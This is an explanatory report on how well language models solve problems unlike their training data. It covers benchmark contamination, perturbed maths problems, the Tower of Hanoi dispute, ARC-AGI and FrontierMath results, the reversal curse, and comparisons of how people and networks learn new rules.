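Most of the decoded models are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. Queloz and Beckmann accept that their evidence comes from relatively small models. They argue that larger ones should be at least as able to form general procedures, partly because they have room to learn rare tasks, whereas small models learn mainly common ones. But they acknowledge that a model with room for a procedure may not form it or rely on it.

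Besides differing in size, many newer models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, whereas the model in the arithmetic experiments had to answer immediately. A model that writes down each carry could add long numbers even if its internal mechanism handles only short ones.

In a study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason in steps with the model it was built from. The original model already had the internal patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. When the researchers added a simple program that chose the next move and nudged the original model towards it, most of the performance gap disappeared. If this result is typical, some of the progress since 2024 may come from models making better use of mechanisms that older models already had.

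## Do language models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Language models do solve problems that were not in their training data, and by late 2026 the best could do research-level mathematics. They are less dependable when a familiar task changes or gets longer. Much of the evidence of this comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones do far better on some kinds of new problem.

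Researchers have traced the calculations inside models mainly for simple tasks, so to judge how models handle harder ones, they need problems that a model can't have seen in training.

### Questions that leak into the training data

Language models train on text from across the internet, which often includes published test questions and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can work out 70 of the 100 questions in a test and has memorised the answers to ten of the others. It scores 80%, but it would get about 70% on new questions of the same kind. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that some of the answers were memorised.

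Developers try to delete test questions from the training text, for example by removing documents that share long runs of words with a test, but this can miss reworded questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares results on the 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions, but models did worse on them, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in their training data.

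GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was so widely used that its problems had probably entered models' training data too. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured how much memorization had raised the scores, using 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style and that were kept unpublished. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he needs $4 more per share and must sell at $44.

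The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new ones may have been slightly easier.

Models' scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The drops tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own questions, a sign that they had partly memorised the test. But even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned to solve school problems, though not as well as its published score implied.

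The leading models may have done well because they could solve the problems without relying on leaked questions, or because their developers had removed those questions from the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop in score, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

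### New numbers and useless facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each template 50 times with different names and numbers. The steps needed to solve each question stayed the same.

They also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. In the longest version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. The same call then comes to $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

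Finally, they added facts that make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190 kiwis, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage of questions each of the five models got right. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out steps before answering.

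| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Useless fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered the two smaller models' scores by six to eight points and barely changed GPT-4o's. Even the larger drops are uncertain, because the original score comes from only 100 questions, each worth a full point. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under a test their critics prefer.

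Extra conditions had a much clearer effect on the smaller models than on o1-preview, which was barely affected. Useless facts lowered every model's score. Some models were still misled by them after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers, although others improved a lot.

People might not ignore all of these facts, because a pupil used to school word problems may expect every number to matter. Some of the questions are also odd. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. The kiwi question is clearer, and subtracting the small kiwis is a mistake.

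### Adding in base nine

All these questions still used ordinary arithmetic. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied the changed-premise test of whether a learner holds a principle. They took 11 kinds of task and altered one assumption in each. For addition, they asked models to work in bases other than ten. In base nine, for example, you carry at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 15 is 43.

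To check that a model had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number follows a given one. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base nine and at least that many in the other bases. The table shows the percentage of sums it got right when told to think step by step.

| Base | Two-digit sums, no examples | Two-digit sums, 16 worked examples | Four-digit sums, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
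| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 83.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 9.1 |

When adding two-digit numbers without being shown examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so they probably appear more in the training data. If GPT-4 had relied only on a general method for carrying, bases 9 and 11 shouldn't have been so much harder, since they are closer to base ten.

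But memorized base-ten answers couldn't have produced 88% accuracy in base nine either, and 16 examples are far too few to cover a table of base-nine sums. GPT-4 seems to have had a partly general method that it didn't use reliably without help. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted what 74% of short Python programs would do, but only 25% when list items were numbered from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, its score fell from 99% to 83% when the premises contradicted common sense.

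Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, but could adapt with enough time. The changed tasks may be slightly harder in themselves, since sums in base nine have more digits on average. All the models were from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about models from 2026.

### Memorising and reasoning at the same time

If a model fails a changed version of a question, this can show that it had memorised the original, but not that it has no method for solving such questions. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie et al., 2024) tested this with puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies.

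Suppose Ann says "Bob is a liar" and Bob says "One of us is a liar and the other isn't." If Ann were truthful, Bob would be a liar, but his statement would be true. So Ann must be lying, and Bob is truthful. Now suppose Ann says "Bob is truthful" and Bob repeats his statement. If Ann were truthful, Bob would be too, but his statement would be false. So Ann is lying again, and this time Bob is also a liar. A model that has memorised the first solution will wrongly call Bob truthful in the second puzzle.

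These puzzles were hard for models without special training. Apart from o1, none of the 17 models tested solved more than 70% of puzzles with two people or 11% of those with eight. Changing the logic of a statement exposed more memorisation than changing the names or wording.

As Xie and colleagues trained models on the puzzles, the models relied more on remembered solutions but also got better at solving new puzzles. Similarly, the networks trained on modular addition sums, some with wrong answers, memorised the wrong answers and still learned the rule.

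### The dispute over larger puzzles

Someone who knows how to solve a small version of a puzzle can often use the same method on a larger one. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models could do the same. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

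To move three disks, the player moves the top two to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then puts the other two on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. With around eight or nine disks, it and the other reasoning models nearly always failed. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached this size, though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

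Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were badly designed. This was clearly true of some items in another puzzle, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple researchers had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. These have no solution, so the models lost marks for not solving them. The researchers later removed these versions.

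In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes many moves but is easy, because two pairs can row across, one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across, without anyone leaving their partner. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where this method doesn't work.

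Lawsen's other main objection was about output length. He estimated that 12 was the largest number of disks for which the list of moves would fit within the 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could write. He acknowledged that the failures began earlier, at around eight disks, but suggested that models stopped early to avoid very long answers, and quoted one model's output to that effect.

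The output limit can't explain most of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still struggled with about eight disks or more.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence that the models understood the method. The program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised it, just as a student can memorise F = ma without being able to use it.

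A sudden collapse can also occur without any change in method. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and can't undo its mistakes. It will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 127 moves 28% of the time, and 255 moves 8% of the time. Telling the model the method wouldn't help if its mistakes were slips in carrying it out.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then tried to put a larger disk on a smaller one. It went on making illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six.

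Researchers have since tried to separate these causes. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write down the position after each move, so researchers can see whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro. It still reports that performance collapses sharply on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of.

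The Apple results therefore show that these models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure unaided. They are much weaker evidence that the models lacked the principle behind it.

### Puzzles with no stored answer

The Tower of Hanoi is famous, so language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of it. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to avoid this problem in its ARC-AGI tests by using a different rule for each puzzle, so that remembering the answer to another puzzle doesn't help. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The foundation doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for official scores.

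By 2026, models could solve nearly all the tasks in this version. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve every game. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July.

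In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one is the same for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, the text it can refer to as it plays.

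The lower score is the right one to compare with other models' scores. But Astra did almost perfectly when it had help keeping track of information it had already gathered, which suggests that it often failed on the standard harness because it lost track of that information. The Tower of Hanoi failures may have had a similar cause.

Memorised answers can't explain these scores. The rapid rise in scores is harder to interpret, because developers can build many similar games and train their models on them. A model trained this way would still have to discover each new game's rules, but it might already have learned how such games usually work.

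### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

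The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers. Correcting that many problems could have raised the score, but it could hardly explain the whole rise from 5% to almost 98%.

Proving a new theorem is a stronger test, because no document contains the answer. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that is not yet public. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Another contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one class of objects.

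Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is strong evidence that those proofs are valid, though people still need to check that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the manuscript. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Other mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts, so the number of correct and new results is unknown.

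### What success on new problems leaves open

A new problem can still be in-distribution if a developer has trained the model on thousands of others in the same format. The model may have learned a method that works only for that format. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 school math problems with one extra condition. It got slightly better at new problems with one extra condition but worse at problems with two.

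Models can also succeed by trying many times. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a computer can check the answers, it can pick out the right one. This works well for finding a proof, but it isn't evidence that the model can apply a principle reliably. A collection of 722 proofs would be much stronger evidence that the model is reliable if the model had attempted 1,000 problems than if it had attempted a million.

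Some of the advantage of reasoning models may also come from making many attempts. Shojaee and colleagues found that on an older set of competition problems, ordinary models were about as likely as reasoning models to succeed at least once in several attempts when both could write the same total amount of text. The reasoning models were clearly better on more recent competitions and medium-sized puzzles.

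How reliably a model solves a problem can also have little to do with how hard the problem would seem to a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles of this size and larger are rarer on the web. GPT-4 likewise did better in base 16 than in the less common base 11. Familiarity seems to have affected how well these models could use a method, even on problems whose answers they couldn't have remembered.

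## How do people and networks compare when both are taught something new?

People who learn a new rule usually need only a few examples and can apply it to changed cases immediately, but in some experiments most people never learn the rule. Networks typically need much more training, and many learn something narrower than the rule. Language models can match people on some of these tasks, depending largely on whether they get the new material in a prompt or through further training.

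### A Sudoku lesson

In Sudoku, each row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain every number from 1 to 9 once. Suppose a row has six empty cells, and the 3s elsewhere in the grid rule out a 3 in five of them. The 3 must then go in the sixth. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught this technique to 271 adults who were new to Sudoku. Each person worked through one example in a tutorial and then tried 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake.

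Each person's practice puzzles asked about the same cell, and the answer always came from the same four numbers. In the 64 test puzzles, the researchers changed the numbers, moved the cell, or switched between a row and a column.

Only 88 people (32%) learned to solve the practice puzzles consistently, but they could also use the technique on the changed puzzles. Changing the numbers made no noticeable difference. Switching between rows and columns slowed them by about a quarter at first and cut their accuracy to 85%, but they soon recovered.

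Many of the others seem to have relied on a heuristic. In each puzzle, two numbers appeared three times and one of them was the answer, so picking one of the two at random would be right half the time. The answers of 84 people fitted this pattern.

Nam and McClelland estimate that 93% of the successful learners were using the technique by the tenth practice puzzle, and that they switched to it suddenly rather than gradually. Most could also give a valid explanation of their method afterwards, which few of the guessers could do.

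Of the mathematics courses people had taken, only high-school algebra and geometry independently predicted success. None of the 40 people who had taken neither course was among the 88 who succeeded. The courses may not have caused this success, since people who take them may differ in other ways. The two courses accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how many puzzles people solved.

Nam and McClelland then trained a network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It did almost perfectly when they changed the row, column or cell, because it was designed to treat all cells alike. But it solved none of the puzzles with new numbers. When the researchers changed the design so that the network also treated all numbers alike, it solved those puzzles too. The network could therefore generalise largely because of how people had designed it.

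The redesigned network also learned much more slowly than people did. It needed only 25 different puzzles, but it had to process each one about 1,600 times, for a total of 40,000 examples. However, people had a tutorial and explanations, while the network got only the right answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better learning ability from that of better teaching.

### Rules and the patterns they leave

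In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) had people and networks play a game without a teacher. The player saw a 7 × 7 grid with one red tile showing and turned over other tiles to find the remaining red ones, while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards the red tiles followed a rule, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical shape.

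For each of eight rules, the researchers also made boards that looked statistically similar but didn't follow the rule. They trained a network to predict the colour of any tile from the other 48. They had this network go over a random board 20 times, choosing each tile's colour again. The finished boards had about as many red tiles as the rule-based ones, and neighbouring tiles were about as likely to match.

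People did better on the boards that followed a rule, while the networks, which had trained on each kind of board separately, did better on average on the lookalikes. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern in all four types of network they tried, including a transformer. Sometimes a network that had trained only on rule-based boards still did better on the lookalikes than on rule-based boards. This is good evidence that it had learned the statistics and not the rule.

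There were exceptions. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on their lookalikes, and the main network did better with real rectangles and crosses than with imitations. Kumar and colleagues also point out that people already know what a rectangle is. And because a network generated the lookalikes, they may have had features that other networks learn easily. The results show that people and these networks learn different things easily, but some of the difference could come from people's prior knowledge.

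### Five chess players

Language models allow a fairer comparison, because they already know many of the same words and people that human learners know. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, made up a ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley and Roosevelt, from best to worst. Learners practised only on statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and said whether each was true or false. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

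The test included reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln", and statements about people further apart in the ranking. This is a mixed case because the learner has to memorise the order of each neighbouring pair, which nothing else implies, but can work out the rest.

Of 72 people, 54 learned the practice statements well enough to be included in the analysis. They got 90% of the test questions right when Einstein ranked above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when Presley ranked higher. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three language models on the same statements. The models memorized every statement but scored only 79% and 73% on the test, and their accuracy on reversed statements was no better than chance.

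The same models did better when they had the practice statements in their prompt. They also learned faster, scoring above 90% on the practice statements after seeing them twice, while people needed to see them ten times and fine-tuned models 35 times. But they still did worse than people on the test, and made more mistakes when Presley ranked above Einstein.

During the test, 37 of the 54 people said they had the full ranking of the five names in mind, and they got nearly everything right. The others seem to have recalled separate pairs, and scored about ten points lower. One of the models also answered almost perfectly when the researchers put the full ranking in the prompt, but it hadn't made the ranking itself, even when told to reason before answering. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer models that write out longer reasoning might make the ranking on their own.

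### The reversal curse

Fine-tuned models had failed on reversed statements before. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but the name always came first. The model produced the right description 50% of the time when a question gave the name, but never produced the right name when a question gave the description. It assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

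When a second set of facts put the description first in training, the model got 97% of questions right in that direction and 0.1% in the other. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that were also trained on other facts in both directions.

Something similar happens with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities it was asked about, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The cause is uncertain because they don't know what text GPT-4 trained on, but celebrities' parents probably appear mostly in text about the celebrities. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of words and word pieces, because most facts come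 up rarely.

Some statements can't be reversed. For example, "Lincoln was a president" isn't enough to answer "Which president?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a failure only when the original statement is enough to answer the reversed question.

The likely cause is how these models are trained. Learning to predict the next word of "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." adjusts the weights so that the name leads to the film, but nothing in that step trains the model to get from the film to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a version of the test, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, scored 0%.

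In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) repeated the test on four datasets. Models that learned only by predicting the next word again scored close to zero. Training that hid some words and made the model fill them in raised the score on invented celebrities to 86% for one model and 45% for another. But when the researchers never hid the name the model later had to produce, the score fell back to zero.

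They also compared the successful models' internal activity when using a fact in each direction. In one model, the two patterns were about as different as those for unrelated facts, and in the other they were only slightly more similar. A single stored fact that worked in both directions should produce similar patterns, so the models seem to have stored each direction as a separate entry, as a lookup table would. The researchers tested only simple relationships between the patterns, so a more complicated link could exist.

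People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as these models, and the people who learned the chess ranking did well on reversed statements.

### In the prompt or in the weights

The reversal curse doesn't occur when the original statement is in the prompt. A model can then look back at "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" while answering, and use what it learned earlier about how such sentences work. After fine-tuning, the model no longer has the sentence to look back at, only a change to its weights that made the sentence easier to predict.

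Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, either putting the full set in its prompt or fine-tuning the model on it. The model answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions about the reversed celebrity facts correctly when the facts were in its prompt, but got nearly all of them wrong after fine-tuning.

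They also tested simple logic with nonsense words. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on such problems but much worse than models with the statements in their prompt. Learning from the prompt also worked better in early tests with a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, especially when there were few examples. So whether a model learns from its prompt or from fine-tuning can matter for principles as well as facts.

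Fine-tuning did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger system. In one test, researchers replaced the words in a realistic hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense, and fine-tuned models could now reverse some statements. Other clues may have helped, since a model that has learned that eagles have wings has another reason to connect them with birds. When all a model knew about a category was which larger category it belonged to, both methods did poorly.

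Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning. They put the training material in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from it, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than one given the original material in its prompt. The added sentences make the knowledge easier to use, but someone still has to arrange for them to be written.

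### Copying answers or trying them out

Developers also train models in two ways that lead to different kinds of generalisation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game in which the player must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, a jack counted as 10, so a jack, 8, 4 and 2 added up to 24. In the test, a jack counted as 11, so the same cards added up to 25, and the model had to find another solution, such as (11 − 8) × 4 × 2. The prompt stated the new values. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained on moves such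 as "north" and "east" and then had to use "left" and "right".

The table shows the percentage of card problems solved and of correct steps along the route, all under the changed rules.

| Task under changed rules | Before this training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
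| Route described in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Route shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at every task, and reinforcement learning made it better. But the gains on the card game were small, and the model still solved only 15% of the problems, which is far from mastery. The model also had some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which Chu and colleagues found it needed to produce answers in a usable format.

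Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found the same collapse on the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and traced it to the prompts. A jack had counted as 10 in every training example, so the model could answer correctly without using the line that stated its value. To check this, they gave models new rules but marked the answers by the old ones. Most of the models scored about as well as they had in training, so they were still applying the old rules well. When the training prompts used several different card values, models did much better with values they had never seen. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped with harder problems, such as ones with five cards.

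Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the length of training matters too. They fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through them, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other subjects and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions had risen from 44% to 63%, and its score on a programming test from 38% to 55%. Training on worked solutions to a simple number game also improved both scores, but by less. Weaker models gained little and mainly wrote longer answers. Stronger models gained more, but they also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

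Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data than supervised fine-tuning. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution and did worse on subjects outside mathematics. When supervised fine-tuning used as many solutions as reinforcement learning, including wrong ones, it did about as well, and with the best mixture of sources it did better.

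Researchers haven't settled the dispute. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that poor training conditions may explain the failures. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage with models that handle images, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. The strongest results for supervised fine-tuning depend partly on reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used, and most of the solutions in the best mixture that Hou and colleagues found, came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently pass on a general method, but in these cases another model had first found good examples of the method by trial and error.

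### Networks that infer the rule

Some fine-tuned models infer a rule that isn't written in any of their training examples. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. If the function were 3x + 2, the examples would pair 3 with 11 and 5 with 17. The models could then define the function and find the input that produces a given output, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. In another experiment, a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could identify the city as Paris.

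This is hard to explain if fine-tuning only stores separate sentences. The result may differ from the reversal curse because one short rule accounts for all the pairs, so a model that represents the rule predicts every example better. Representing a fact in reverse doesn't improve any of the predictions a model makes in training. But the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated rules.

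Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) compared people with a network on an invented language. People saw, for instance, that "dax" meant a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "dax fep" three red ones. They then had to work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow ones. The full language had other words that combined or reordered the circles. People got about 81% of the test phrases right, and the network about 82%.

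The network was an ordinary transformer, but it was trained in an unusual way, on a long series of small languages in which the words kept changing their meanings. Memorising what "dax" meant was therefore useless, and the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples it was given. Lake and Baroni also included typical human mistakes in the training, so the network's similar errors are weaker evidence that it thinks like people. It failed completely on a related task that needed longer answers than those in its training. It had learned to recombine words, but only within the range of problems its training covered.

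### Do people learn in a different way?

Some researchers think people learn by forming explicit rules, while networks adjust gradually to examples. The Sudoku experiment fits this view, since the successful learners improved suddenly and could explain what they were doing. The chess experiment fits it too, since the best learners made a ranking without being asked to. But two-thirds of the people in the Sudoku experiment didn't learn the technique, so not all adults form rules automatically. Nam and McClelland suggest that people gradually learn to form them through years of using instructions and explanations.

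Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued in 2020 that brains and large networks have more in common than this suggests. On their account, both fit an enormous number of examples directly and handle new cases by interpolation, filling in the gaps between those examples. A person who has seen thousands of faces can recognise a new one without any simple rule for faces. On this view, neither a brain nor a network should be expected to do well far outside its experience.

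This fits the exemplar learners in the function-learning experiments, whose answers stayed close to those they had practised. It is harder to apply to someone who practises on a row of a Sudoku grid and then correctly solves a column. A defender could reply that adults have seen many grids and solved many problems by elimination, so a column still lies within their experience. But if a lifetime of experience can make almost anything count as interpolation, the theory is hard to test. Hasson and his colleagues apply it mainly to fast, automatic thinking, and treat deliberate reasoning as built on top of that.

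### A lifetime or a conversation?

A network may process thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from ten, but the person doesn't start from nothing. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a blog post about ChatGPT, argues that training a language model is comparable to human evolution. A person's lifetime would then be comparable to the conversation, in which the model learns from its prompt. On that view, the chess experiment should compare people with models that were given the statements in their prompt, and the models' poor results after fine-tuning would matter much less.

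One reader objected that nearly all of an adult's knowledge must come from experience, because the human genome is far too small to hold it. The genome has a few billion units at most, while the brain has trillions of connections. The post's author later withdrew most of the argument. Neither kind of model learning corresponds closely to a human lifetime. What a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends unless something stores it, whereas a person can still use a lesson years later.

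Han and McClelland suggest that human learning combines features of both. A person stores experiences, recalls the relevant ones, reasons about them and remembers the result. A language model could do something similar if it had a separate memory and used its prompt to reason about what it retrieved. This would extend complementary learning systems theory, in which the brain also has a fast memory for single experiences. The remedy that Lampinen and colleagues found is similar, because the model draws conclusions from material in its prompt and then trains on them.
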